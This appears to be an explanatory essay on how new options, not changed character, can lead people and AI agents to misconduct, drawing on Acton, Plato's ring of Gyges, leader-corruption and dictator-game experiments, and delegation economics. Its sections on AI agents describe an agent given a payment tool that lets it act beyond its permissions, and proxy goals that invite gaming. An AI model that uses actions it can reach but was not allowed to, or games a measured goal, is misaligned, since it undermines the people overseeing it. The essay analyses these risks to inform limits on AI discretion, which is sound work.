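# Opportunity as a source of misconduct: what people and AI agents do when new options open up

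## Opportunity as one of the ways power corrupts

People who gain power often behave worse than they did before. The usual explanation is that power changed their character, but another is that their new position made it possible for them to do useful but forbidden things they couldn't do before. If so, a person can start to misbehave on the day of a promotion without any change in character. The same reasoning applies to anything that chooses among acts in pursuit of a goal, including AI systems that carry out tasks on computers.

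Discussions of how power corrupts tend to start with a sentence by the English historian Lord Acton: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Acton wrote it on 5 April 1887 in a private letter to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman who had written a history of the papacy. First Things' *Power and corruption* recounts that Acton had written a critical review of that history for a journal Creighton edited, and that Creighton printed the review but objected to it in private. The letters in *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887) are largely about the medieval popes who set up the Inquisition. Creighton wanted historians to be slow to condemn people in authority. Acton answered that any presumption should be against the powerful and should grow with their power, because "Historic responsibility has to make up for the want of legal responsibility," meaning that historians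 had to judge popes whom no court would try.

The dictum therefore began as a rule about whom to suspect. Acton did not explain in the letter how power corrupts, but his examples suggest that opportunity plays a part. He wrote that anyone would hang a man of no position like François Ravaillac, who stabbed Henry IV of France. Yet Elizabeth I, if the reports were true, asked a gaoler to murder Mary Stuart, and William III ordered a minister to wipe out a Scottish clan. Ravaillac, with his knife, could not have destroyed a clan even if he had wanted to. Creighton's reply, four days later, also suggests that opportunity matters, describing the rulers of the past as "men like myself, sorely tempted by the possession of power".

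### Three readings of the dictum

"Power corrupts" can mean that power changes a person's character. Brian Klaas, a political scientist who conducted more than 500 interviews for his book *Corruptible*, defended this reading on Sean Carroll's podcast, in *Brian Klaas on Power and the Temptation of Corruption*. One of his examples is Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, who told him that for a year people stood and cheered whenever he entered a room, and laughed uproariously even at his terrible jokes. Klaas argues that such treatment starts to change how a person thinks. He also cites psychological experiments, but calls their recreations of power "somewhat flimsy" because researchers can't give a volunteer the power of a president.

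Alternatively, power may attract people who were already corrupt or easily corruptible. The Blog of the APA's *The Psychology of Political Power* (2022) quotes the novelist Frank Herbert's view that power "is magnetic to the corruptible". Klaas described some evidence for this to Carroll. Economists asked students to roll a die 42 times and report their own scores, and paid them more for more sixes. An honest student should report about seven sixes, so the researchers could estimate how much the students lied. In India, where the civil service had a reputation for bribery, the students who lied tended to want civil service jobs. In Denmark, the honest students wanted those jobs and the dishonest ones preferred business. Every student had the same chance to lie, so this is reasonable evidence that the students themselves differed. But it only covers the jobs they wanted, so it doesn't show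 what any of them would do in office.

Finally, power may simply make misconduct possible. Klaas calls this "opportunity knocks", and according to LeadershipNow's *Corruptible* (2022), a summary of his book, he lists it among four reasons why power looks more corrupting than it is. We judge who is bad by how often they do bad things, and forget to ask how often each person had an easy chance. Two of his other reasons are separate from opportunity. Leaders sometimes have only bad options, and the public watches them more closely than it watches anyone else. The remaining reason, that bad people get better at being bad with practice, is more closely related to opportunity than Klaas's list implies, because skill also extends what a person can do. An experienced embezzler knows ways of moving money that a beginner doesn't, even if the two are equally greedy and hold the same post.

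A leader's life story alone rarely shows why he behaved worse after gaining power. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* (2017) discusses Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whom many saw as a reformer early in his career and who later, facing corruption charges, imprisoned hundreds of police officers, prosecutors, journalists and generals. The article considers whether power changed him or whether ruthless people rise. But a mayor of Istanbul cannot imprison generals, so his record would look much the same if neither explanation were true and only his means had grown. Experiments can also mix changes in the person with changes in opportunity. The article treats a study by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues as a measure of how power alters people, but the study also varied how many other people's pay a leader could set.

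The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Careful recruitment helps if the problem is who applies, but it does much less to screen out people who have a good record only because they never had the chance to misbehave.

### A clerk with a key to the safe

Suppose a clerk works in a small shop where only the owner has a key to the safe. On Monday the owner gives her a copy so that she can put away the day's takings.

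Her *option set* is all the acts she can carry out in a given situation. On Sunday it included serving customers, locking the door and going home. From Monday it also includes opening the safe. Opening the safe is an *affordance* of the key, meaning an act that a tool, a permission or an environment makes possible for an agent. Her *permission* is what the owner allows her to do, and it covers less than she can now do. She may put money into the safe but may not take any home. If she takes some, or tries to and fails, she has committed a *violation*.

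An *opportunity* exists when the option set contains a forbidden or harmful act that would serve the agent's aims. If the clerk has debts and cares about nothing else, she has an opportunity now that she has the key. Her *disposition* is how she would choose from each option set she might face, including sets she has never had. An owner who has watched her for ten years with the safe locked knows only how she chooses when she cannot open it, which may be the less interesting part of her disposition.

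On the opportunity reading, the clerk's options grow while her preferences stay fixed. Let *A* be her option set before Monday and *B* the set from Monday on, which contains everything in *A* and some further acts. Her preferences rank these acts, and she always takes the highest-ranked one available. In *A* that was going home. If taking the cash is in *B* but not in *A*, and she ranks it above going home, then on Monday her highest-ranked available act is a forbidden one, and she takes the cash. She already ranked theft above going home on Sunday, but nothing she could do then would have shown it.

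If an agent's ranking of acts stays fixed, then, leaving ties aside, new options can change what she does only if she chooses one of them. If none ranks above her old favourite, she keeps doing what she did before. So if the clerk starts insulting customers after she gets her key, the new options alone can't be the reason, because she could always have insulted them. Either her preferences or beliefs have changed, or insulting customers now has milder consequences for her.

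People use the word "opportunity" for three different changes. When a clerk gets a key to her employer's safe, the key may let her do something new, if she had no other way in. If she owns a drill and knows how to use it, she could already have taken the money, and the key makes the theft easier. And if the owner goes away for a month, any theft would go unwatched, whether or not she has a key. Strictly speaking, only the first change adds to her options. The other two make an option she already had more attractive, which can be enough to turn it into an opportunity.

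Some invented figures show how this works. Let the gain from a theft be

*g* − *c* − *pF*,

where *g* is the money in the safe, *c* the cost of getting at it, *p* the chance of being caught and *F* the loss if caught. Going home counts as zero. Put £1,000 in the safe, value the trouble of drilling at £600, and set the chance of being caught at one half and the loss at £1,600. Drilling then comes to 1,000 − 600 − 800, or minus £400, and the clerk goes home. With the key, *c* falls to nothing and theft is worth £200. If instead she has only the drill but the owner's absence cuts the chance of being caught to one in twenty, theft is worth 1,000 − 600 − 80, or £320. Either change is sufficient, and neither touches what she wants.

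This clerk cares only about money and punishment. A clerk who minds stealing for its own sake needs one more term, *m*, to subtract from the gain. If *m* is £5,000, going home wins in every case above. The key still enlarges her option set, and the owner's absence still removes the risk, but neither creates an opportunity for her, because theft would not serve her aims. Opportunity thus depends on the agent as well as on the situation. (A clerk who wants the money and also judges that she should not take it feels temptation, which a single ranking describes poorly.)

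### The ring of Gyges

The oldest well-known test of the opportunity reading is a story in Book II of Plato's *The Republic*, written in the fourth century BC. Socrates has been arguing that it is better to be just than unjust. His companion Glaucon is not satisfied, so he restates the case for injustice as strongly as he can to make Socrates answer it, though he says he does not hold this view himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* divides his speech into three claims: justice is a compromise among people who fear suffering injustice, people practise it only because they must, and an unjust man with a good reputation is happier than a just man with a bad one. Glaucon uses the story to support the second claim.

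Gyges is a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia. After a storm and an earthquake, he climbs down into an opening in the ground, finds a corpse inside a hollow bronze horse, and takes a gold ring from its finger. Later, sitting among the other shepherds, he happens to turn the setting of the ring towards his palm and becomes invisible. When he turns it outwards, he reappears. After testing this several times, he gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom.

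We can conclude little from the story alone because we never learn whether Gyges was just before he found the ring. So Glaucon asks his listeners to imagine two rings, one given to a just man and the other to an unjust man. He claims that nobody would have the strength to keep his hands off other people's goods when he could "safely take what he liked out of the market". He says the two men "would both come at last to the same point", which would prove that the just man had been just only out of necessity.

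The argument depends largely on the word "safely". Anyone in a market can pick up goods and walk off, but the ring removes the risk. In the terms of the clerk's sum, Glaucon is claiming that *m* is zero for everybody and that only *pF* keeps people honest. The ring brings *p* close to zero, and the two men then behave alike. Gyges also needs a second new resource, the messenger's post, which brings him to the queen. The story would be a cleaner test without it.

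Glaucon's brother Adeimantus adds that people who condemn injustice do so from cowardice, age or weakness, and that they become as unjust as they can once they get the power. But he allows for exceptions, namely people with an inborn, god-given hatred of injustice and people who have attained knowledge of the truth. These people have a large *m*. The brothers' view then differs from a more hopeful one largely over how many such people there are. A thought experiment cannot settle that, because Glaucon is predicting what the two men would do without having seen anyone do it.

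Socrates takes most of the dialogue to reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato’s Ethics and Politics in The Republic* describes his answer as an account of the soul, which he divides into reason, spirit (the part that cares about honour) and appetite. A person is just when all three work as they should, and Socrates argues that a just person is always better off than an unjust one, whatever other people believe about him. In Book X he concludes that a man should do what is just "whether he have the ring of Gyges or not".

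This may succeed as a reply to the question of how one ought to live, but it is weaker against Glaucon's prediction. Socrates was asked about people who do just acts and answered about people with well-ordered souls, so he still has to show that someone with a well-ordered soul won't steal when theft is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no real argument for this in Book IV and suggests reading it as a "bold empirical hypothesis" that psychologists would have to test. It also describes two ways Plato might support the claim. Knowledge of the good might itself motivate just acts, or a careful upbringing might fix the right responses so deeply that they survive any circumstances. Both imply that a disposition can hold even when a person gets options they have never had before, which Glaucon denies.

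### Adding a tool to an AI agent

Glaucon's experiment requires two people who stay the same while their powers change. This is hard to arrange with people, though easier with AI agents, because a month with the key may change the clerk's habits as well as her options.

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that its developers set by training it. An *AI agent* here is a language model that acts through tools in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

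Suppose a company wants its agent to pay invoices, so a developer connects the agent to the company's bank account and adds a payment tool to its list of tools. The model's weights stay the same. Before the change, if the model had written an instruction to send £900 to some account, nothing would have happened, but now the same instruction would transfer the money. The agent's options have grown, much as the clerk's did on Monday.

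Here too, the agent can have options it isn't permitted to use. The company may tell it to pay only invoices that a manager has approved, but it can still make other payments unless someone also configures the bank connection to refuse them.

An agent's disposition is how the model, with its current weights, would act in each such arrangement of tools and tasks. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a disposition is better described as a set of probabilities for each arrangement than as a single act. A researcher can run the same weights with and without the payment tool, as many times as needed, and compare what the agent does. But the model has to read a description of the tool before it can use it, so adding the tool changes the agent's information as well as its options. A careful comparison has to separate these two changes, for instance by describing the tool in both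 runs and connecting it in only one.

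## What people do when they are given one more option

The sum that decided whether the clerk would open the safe also works for a crowd of people, where it gives predictions that researchers can test. Leave out *c*, the trouble of getting at the money, because it hardly matters when the harmful act is a circle around a number on a form. A person then breaks a rule when

*g* > *m* + *pF*,

where, as before, *g* is the gain, *m* is how much the person minds (their *inner cost*) and *pF* is the expected penalty. This is a *threshold model*, because each person keeps the rule until the available gain passes a certain level and breaks it above that level.

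Suppose ten people can break a rule anonymously, so that the expected penalty is zero. Their inner costs are 20 points, 40 points, 60 points and so on up to 200. If the most profitable forbidden act earns 50 points, only the people with inner costs of 20 and 40 commit it. If an act that earns 150 points then becomes available, the five people with inner costs from 60 to 140 also break the rule. The number of violators rises from two to seven, although nobody's inner cost has changed. With an expected penalty of 30 points, the new option would still add five violators, raising the number from zero to five.

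This example assumes that people mind a large breach no more than a small one. If so, anyone willing to break the rule at all should go for the 150 points. If some people still choose the 50-point act when the larger one is available, they must mind the larger breach more.

### Leaders with a fourth way to split the money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment similar to this example, using real money. They split power into two parts, the number of people a leader can affect and the number of options the leader has for affecting them, and varied each separately.

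Study 1 involved 478 students from three business school classes in Switzerland, 162 of whom were randomly made leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to pay themselves and either one or three followers, who sat in the same room and had no say. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. A "prosocial" option cost the leader 10 points and gave each follower 20 more. An "antisocial" option gave the leader 50 extra points and took 60 from the followers in total. Some leaders also had a "very antisocial" option, which gave them 150 extra points and took 180 from the followers in total. The instructions used none of these labels except "default". At $5.60 per 100 points, the antisocial option was worth an extra $2.80 to the leader and the very antisocial one an extra $8.40.

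The researchers then estimated how likely leaders in each position were to choose either of the two antisocial options. With one follower and three options, the probability was .39. Adding the fourth option raised it to .59, and adding two followers instead raised it to .61. Adding both raised it to .78.

Adding the fourth option is the only direct test of the threshold model. Leaders gained 50 points from the antisocial option and did the same total harm whether they had one follower or three, but with three, each follower lost 20 points rather than 60. Leaders may have minded that less. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare it to officials raiding public funds, where each taxpayer loses very little. If leaders did mind less, extra followers would lower *m* in the model, whereas the fourth option raises the largest available *g*.

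No leader in Study 1 broke a rule, because the researchers permitted every split on the sheet. The word "default" was the only hint that one of the splits was normal. The study therefore shows how many people will harm others for money when they are allowed to, which is slightly different from how many will break a rule to do it.

### Why their own model needs power to change the leader

The rise from .39 to .59 is what a threshold model with a fixed inner cost would predict. But Bendahan and colleagues used a different model, in which the inner cost is proportional to the size of the breach. Let *x* be how far the leader goes in taking money and *n* the furthest that people consider acceptable. Each unit of *x* brings the leader *l* points, and each unit beyond *n* also brings a psychological cost of *k* points. For a leader who goes beyond the norm, the value of the choice is

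*L* + *lx* − *k*(*x* − *n*),

where *L* is the money the leader starts with.

If *k* is larger than *l*, the leader loses more than they gain with each step beyond the norm, so they stop at the norm no matter how many further steps become available. If *k* is smaller than *l*, each step is worth taking, so the leader was already going as far as the old options allowed. Adding a more extreme option therefore makes existing violators go further but doesn't create new ones.

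A leader who minds each point of antisocial gain as much as losing 1.2 points refuses both the 50-point and the 150-point option in the experiment. To this leader, the first is worth 50 − 60 = −10 and the second 150 − 180 = −30. A leader who minds any antisocial choice as much as losing 60 points, whatever the gain, also refuses the first option, at −10, but accepts the second, at 150 − 60 = +90.

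Bendahan and colleagues get new violators from their model by assuming that *k*, the leader's cost for each point gained, falls as power rises. They base this on psychological research suggesting that powerful people pay less attention to norms and to the people they affect. If power cut *k* from 1.2 points to 0.8, both antisocial options would become worthwhile. However, the extra option would then work partly by changing the leader, so the experiment would no longer test opportunity alone.

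They also consider an inner cost that rises faster than the breach, but this doesn't produce new violators among unchanged leaders either. If a breach three times as large carries at least three times the inner cost, anyone who refuses 50 points will also refuse 150. An unchanged person who refuses the smaller breach will commit the larger one only if their inner cost grows more slowly than the gain, and the simplest example is a fixed cost.

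Study 1 can't show which account is right, because each leader made only one choice, and that choice would look the same whether the leader's inner cost was fixed or had dropped.

### Leaders who knew the norm

In Study 2, the researchers established a clear norm for leaders. Before assigning roles, they asked business students which split a "responsible leader" should choose. About 81% named the default, 16% the prosocial option and 3% the antisocial one. The researchers announced these results to everyone.

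The 168 students who became leaders then each made 15 decisions, in three stages of five. The 96 leaders in the comparison group had one follower and three options throughout. The other 72 started the same way, but got two more followers in the second stage and a very antisocial option in the third.

Among the leaders who gained power, the estimated probability of choosing an antisocial split in all five rounds of a stage rose from .20 to .25, and then to .39 when they got an extra option. In the comparison group it stayed between .13 and .15, so practice or boredom can't explain the rise. But the leaders already had three followers when they got the extra option, and nobody in Study 2 got the option alone, so we can't tell how much it would have raised the probability without the followers.

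Many leaders also went against their own stated views. Among people who hadn't endorsed the antisocial split in the poll, 47% of the comparison group never chose it in the second and third stages, compared with only 19% of the leaders who gained power.

Several weeks earlier, participants had completed a personality questionnaire that measured their honesty. Leaders who scored higher on honesty made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but their antisocial choices increased with power about as much as other leaders' did. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that honesty did not protect leaders from the effect of power.

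The threshold model suggests why that might happen even if honesty is real and stable. Suppose honest people misbehave only when they can gain more than around 100 points, and less honest people when they can gain more than around 40. The honest group behaves better when the most anyone can gain is 50 points. If a 150-point option is added, the honest people are the ones who start to misbehave, since the others were already taking the money. Honesty would protect only people whose thresholds were above 150. Still, the evidence that honesty gave no protection is fairly thin. Only 72 leaders gained power, and the estimate of how honesty changed power's effect is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

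The estimated effect of power on the growth of antisocial choices was more than twice as large for leaders with high testosterone as for leaders with low testosterone. The researchers measured the hormone rather than altering it, so something correlated with testosterone could be responsible for the difference.

Bendahan and colleagues suggest that power leaves people "inoculated against the psychological costs" of breaking norms. That may be true, but their results can be explained without it.

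### Looking for a change in moral reasoning

Extra options might change people in ways that don't show up in how they split money. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) looked for changes in moral reasoning. They repeated the design of Study 1 with undergraduates at a European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders.

The leaders learned how many followers and options they had, then took a short version of the Defining Issues Test before choosing a split. The test presents moral dilemmas unrelated to the game. In one, a doctor must decide whether to give a patient in pain an overdose of painkillers. Participants rate and rank 12 considerations for each dilemma, and their score reflects how much weight they give to principles such as justice and the common good. Considerations such as personal advantage or the approval of others don't add to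 the score.

The extra option made leaders' choices more self-interested but had no significant effect on their moral reasoning scores. Having extra followers lowered those scores by about 6.6 points, from an average of around 39, but had no significant effect on how leaders split the money.

The table gives the share of leaders in each position who chose an antisocial or very antisocial split.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues, Study 1 (estimated) | Giurge and colleagues (counted) |
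|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% (10 of 42) |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% (9 of 34) |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% (23 of 43) |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% (14 of 30) |

The extra option had a large effect in both experiments, while extra followers mattered only in the first. In the later study, across both group sizes, 19 of 76 leaders with three options (25%) chose an antisocial split, compared with 37 of 73 leaders with four (51%).

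These counts of antisocial choices are easier to interpret than the main statistical result because they avoid two problems with its scoring. Giurge and colleagues scored the default as 1, the prosocial option as 2, the antisocial option as 3 and the very antisocial option as 4. Only leaders with four options could score a 4, so the average would rise if leaders who would have behaved antisocially anyway chose the very antisocial option instead. Leaders who give up money for followers also score as more self-interested than those who keep the default.

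A more serious caveat is that the result depends on excluding 14 participants, whose sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity. When the researchers included them, the effect of extra options on self-interested choices was no longer significant. They suggest that leaders may hold back when followers could work out who they are. The threshold model would explain this as an expected penalty that is no longer close to zero, even if the penalty is only an awkward conversation afterwards. But the loss of significance could also mean that the effect is fragile.

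The experiment also gives evidence about how people's discomfort with a violation depends on its size. With four options available, 16 of the 73 leaders took the 150 points, but 21 took only the 50. If every violation caused the same discomfort, nobody would have settled for the 50, so these 21 people evidently minded the larger violation more. Yet if everyone's discomfort rose in proportion to the violation, the fourth option shouldn't have increased the number of violators, and it did. The simplest explanation that doesn't assume anyone changed is that people differ, with discomfort rising steeply for some and hardly at all for others.

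Another explanation is that the very antisocial option made the antisocial one look moderate. Giurge and colleagues argue against this because leaders with four options chose the milder antisocial split only slightly more often than leaders with three (29% against 25%). This isn't decisive, because some leaders who would have taken 50 points may have taken 150 instead, while a similar number who would have behaved well took 50. The researchers propose a cleaner design that would give the three-option group the very antisocial split in place of the milder one, so that every leader had the same extreme option.

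The moral reasoning results favour the opportunity account only mildly. The extra option was estimated to lower moral reasoning scores by about 3 points, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true drop could be as large as the one that extra followers caused. A person's views about a doctor and a dying patient may also be a poor guide to how much they mind taking money from a classmate.

### Options that matter to people who don't take them

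As argued in the previous section, if an agent's ranking of acts stays fixed, a new option can change its behaviour only if the agent picks that option. The *dictator game* is a good way to test this with people. In the usual version, one participant, the "dictator", receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has to accept that amount. Most dictators give something, and many economists have taken this as a sign that people care about fairness.

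List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, changed only what dictators could do. Everyone started with $5, and dictators received another $5. In the ordinary game, they could give away any part of the extra $5, and 17 of 24 gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, only 16 of 46 gave anything. When they could take up to $5, 5 of 50 gave, and at least half took $4.50 or more.

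Some of the fall in giving came from people who chose the new option. List's averages imply that about ten of the 46 dictators took the dollar. The share of dictators who gave something fell by 36 percentage points, from 71% to 35%. Those ten account for at most about 22 of those points, even if all of them would have given something in the ordinary game. It seems that the option to take also led some people who didn't take to stop giving. The ordinary game had only 24 dictators, though, so the remaining gap could be chance.

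This fall in giving is a problem for the standard economic models of generosity, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. In those models, someone who freely gives a stranger $2 has no reason to take $1 from the same stranger just because taking becomes possible. List suggests that the available options change the social norm. Giving nothing is the most selfish act in the ordinary game, but it becomes fairly decent once taking is possible. If so, how bad an act feels depends partly on what else the person could have done.

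His results also contain a rough test of the threshold model. When the limit on taking was $5, nearly twice as many people took the full amount as when it was $1. List points out that, if the moral cost of taking is fixed, many more people must have a cost below $5 than below $1. He reran the $5 version with money that both players had earned by sorting mail for half an hour. Only 13 of 47 dictators took anything, and about two thirds neither gave nor took. The possible gain was the same, so people probably minded taking earned money more.

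Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that giving people the option to take money can lead them to take it instead of giving. He considers whether people's evaluations depend on the set of options, or whether participants are looking for clues about what the experimenter expects. He thinks his data favour the second explanation.

The leader experiments have this problem too. A student who reads on an official sheet that they may take 180 points from their followers gains an option, but may also conclude that taking money is part of the game. Neither experiment separates the effect of the option from the effect of that conclusion. The same difficulty came up with the AI agent and its payment tool, because the tool's description was itself new information.

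### Larger budgets for Brazilian mayors

Researchers can rarely assign power at random outside the laboratory, but government rules sometimes have a similar effect. In Brazil, the federal money a municipality receives jumps when its population passes certain thresholds. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013) estimated the effect of extra money by comparing places just below a threshold with places just above it, a method called regression discontinuity. A few extra residents should make little difference to how honest a mayor is, so a sudden difference in corruption at the threshold probably comes from the money.

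Brollo and colleagues found that larger transfers increased observed corruption. This fits the threshold model, since a mayor with a larger budget has more to steal. They also argue, as quoted in José Roberto Afonso's *Windfall of Resources (Brollo, Nannicini, Perotii, Tabellini)*, that incumbents have more room to take money "without disappointing voters". A mayor with a windfall can steal some of it and still pay for better services than before. In the model's terms, the windfall raises the gain and lowers the expected penalty. Todesco's *More Transfers, More Corruption* reports that incumbents with larger transfers were more likely to win re-election, even though they took more.

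The extra money also led to mayoral candidates with less education on average. Brollo and colleagues argue that corrupt income attracts people with worse prospects elsewhere. So some of the extra corruption may come from different people in office rather than from the same people with more to steal. The leader experiments rule out this explanation by choosing leaders at random. The Brazilian study involves real officials and real public money, but it can't isolate the effect of opportunity as well as those experiments can.

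### Lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) found that people were more honest when more money was at stake, contrary to what the evidence above might suggest. The researchers handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets, some with no money and others with varying amounts, at public and private institutions in 355 cities across 40 countries. They recorded whether the person who received each wallet contacted its owner.

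According to the University of Michigan, people reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with about $13. They reported 72% of the wallets with a large sum. In 38 of the 40 countries, people were more likely to report a wallet with money than one without. Shalvi, who wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American that this was a "very clear, robust finding". In a survey described by the University of Zurich, both academic economists and members of the public tended to expect the fuller wallets to disappear more often.

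A threshold model with a fixed aversion to dishonesty makes the same wrong prediction. Everyone who received a wallet could keep it, so the options were much the same each time and only the gain differed. For the return rate to rise with the money, the aversion to keeping the wallet has to grow faster than the money does, at least for many people. Cohn and colleagues think it does, because people care about the owner and don't want to see themselves as thieves. Both motives grow stronger as dishonesty becomes more profitable, according to the abstract reprinted at the Deutscher Präventionstag.

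To test whether concern for the owner leads people to return lost wallets, researchers put a key in some of them. A key is valuable to its owner but worthless to a stranger, so it shouldn't affect someone who cares only about their own gain. PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets* reports that people were more likely to contact the owner when the wallet contained a key. Concern for the owner therefore explains part of the behaviour. This test doesn't measure how much people fear feeling like a thief, because keeping a key brings no profit.

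The wallet result may not be a general rule about temptation. Ethics Unwrapped points out that a stranger had just handed the wallet over instead of keeping it, which may have encouraged the next person to be honest too. Reporting a wallet also takes some effort. Someone who doesn't report an empty wallet isn't necessarily a thief, and may just think nobody will miss it. Part of the rise from 40% to 51% could come from people who thought an email was worth sending only if the wallet contained money.

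Still, the wallet belongs to somebody, and keeping the cash is plainly theft. In the dictator games, the money had come from a researcher a few minutes earlier, and the instructions listed taking it as one of the choices. List's version, in which people earned the money by sorting mail, falls between these cases, and fewer people took money there than when nobody had earned it. This suggests that a larger gain from breaking a rule leads the most additional people to break it when they can tell themselves that the money isn't really anyone's or that taking it is allowed.

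## Why more options make an imperfect goal more dangerous

The leaders in the experiments knew they were taking money from other people. But extra options can also lead to harm when an agent doesn't want to take anything from anyone and its goal differs only slightly from that of the person it works for. Economists have studied such agents for decades, mostly with managers and officials in mind, and computer scientists have proved related results about machines that learn from rewards.

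### How much discretion to give a biased agent

In economics, a *principal* is someone who hands a decision to an agent. The principal sets the agent's *discretion*, the range of acts the agent may choose from. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) traces the standard model of this choice to Bengt Holmström's 1977 work. In it, the agent knows more about the situation than the principal but has somewhat different preferences, and the principal can't fix this by paying more for better decisions. The principal can only allow some acts and forbid others. Economists have since applied the model to tariff caps, fiscal rules and the regulation of monopolies.

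Suppose a shop owner lets a manager decide how much stock to order each week. The right amount, *s*, depends on demand and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the manager knows *s*, but the manager likes full shelves and always aims for *s* + 0.2. The owner's loss is the squared distance between the order and *s*, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

If the owner gives no discretion and orders 0.5 every week, the average loss is

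∫₀¹ (0.5 − *s*)² d*s* = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

If the manager may order any amount, every order is 0.2 too high and the loss is always 0.2² = 0.040. The owner is still better off than before, because the manager's knowledge reduces the loss by more than the bias increases it.

Now suppose the owner allows any order up to 0.8. When *s* is below 0.6, the manager orders *s* + 0.2 as before and the loss is 0.040. This happens in 60% of weeks, which adds 0.6 × 0.040 = 0.024 to the average. When *s* is above 0.6, the manager wants more than 0.8 and has to settle for 0.8. The order is then sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but never by more than 0.2. These weeks add

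∫ (0.8 − *s*)² d*s* from 0.6 to 1, or about 0.005,

which brings the total to 0.029.

The same steps work for any cap *c* between 0.2 and 1.2. The average loss is

0.04(*c* − 0.2) + [0.2³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.

Its slope is 0.04 − (1 − *c*)², which is negative below *c* = 0.8 and positive above it. Raising the cap therefore helps the owner up to 0.8 and hurts beyond that.

| What the manager may order | Owner's average loss |
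|---|---|
| Only 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Anything up to 0.5 | 0.056 |
| Anything up to 0.8 | 0.029 |
| Anything up to 1 | 0.035 |
| Anything | 0.040 |

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a general condition for the best cap. The cap should be the act that the principal would choose knowing only that the agent has hit it. Here the manager hits a cap of 0.8 when *s* is above 0.6, and *s* averages exactly 0.8 in those weeks.

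The best cap rules out some orders that would occasionally be right. When the right amount, *s*, is 0.95, the owner wants an order of 0.95 but gets 0.8. Allowing that order wouldn't fix this, because a manager with no cap orders 0.95 only when *s* is 0.75.

The best amount of discretion depends on the manager's bias. With a bias of *b*, the best cap is 1 − *b*, and the loss under it is *b*² − 4*b*³/3. If the bias rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the loss under unlimited discretion is 0.090, which is worse than giving no discretion, while a cap of 0.7 reduces the loss to 0.054. At a bias of 0.5, the best cap is 0.5. The manager always wants at least that much and so always orders 0.5, which makes delegating no better than having the owner place the order.

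### Which options do the damage

A simple cap isn't always the best limit. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that the best set of permitted acts is a single unbroken range when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. In other cases, it can be better to forbid some acts in the middle of the range while permitting those on either side.

Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, reach a similar conclusion for an agent who faces only a few possible situations. Suppose the right order is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the owner permits only those two amounts. When 0 is right, the manager wants 0.2 but orders 0, the closer of the two. When 1 is right, the manager wants 1.2 and orders 1. The owner loses nothing, even though the manager is as biased as before. If the owner also permits 0.2, the manager orders it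 whenever 0 is right, and the average loss rises from zero to 0.02. The new option does harm even though it lies between the original two, which were too far apart for the manager's small bias to affect the order.

Anesi and Seidmann use juries as an example. Many people believe that juries are too keen to avoid deadlock, and so may compromise by convicting on a lesser charge when the evidence for a more serious one is unclear. Judges therefore tell jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. A juror who thinks the defendant may have committed murder, but certainly didn't commit manslaughter, can't use manslaughter as a compromise.

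Limits also have a drawback that doesn't appear in the stock example, where the manager knows *s* without effort. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent has to work to find out which act is right, and has little reason to do so if the principal leaves nothing to decide. When the agent's bias is small, the best set of allowed acts for the principal excludes those around the one the agent would pick in ignorance, which makes staying ignorant less attractive. Under some conditions, the principal even prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because excluding those acts then does the principal less harm.

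All of these results assume that the principal knows the agent's bias. This is a strong assumption about an AI system, and economists have begun to drop it. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), a designer consults an AI without knowing whether it wants to help or to hurt. The designer limits the AI's information and discretion to bound the harm if it wants to hurt.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that handing over every decision an agent might face requires the agent's values to be nearly the same as the principal's. But it also gives a reason to accept some misalignment, since a capable agent with slightly wrong values may do better than a perfectly aligned one that can handle fewer problems. The shop example roughly illustrates this. An unbiased manager who can work only half the weeks, with the owner ordering 0.5 in the others, produces an average loss of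 0.042. The biased manager, working every week without a cap, produces an average loss of 0.040.

### When the goal itself is a measurement

The stock manager's bias is mild because, even with complete freedom, the manager never orders more than 0.2 too much, which keeps the average loss at 0.04. An agent that pursues a measurement of what its principal wants has no such limit.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect untested qualities, such as curiosity and creative thinking, to drill tested skills. One ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina gave students the answers to a statewide test. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers can steer effort either by rewarding a task or by restricting the alternatives to it. Restrictions matter most where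 performance is hard to measure. In their model, a salesperson on commission should get more freedom to do personal business at work than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work.

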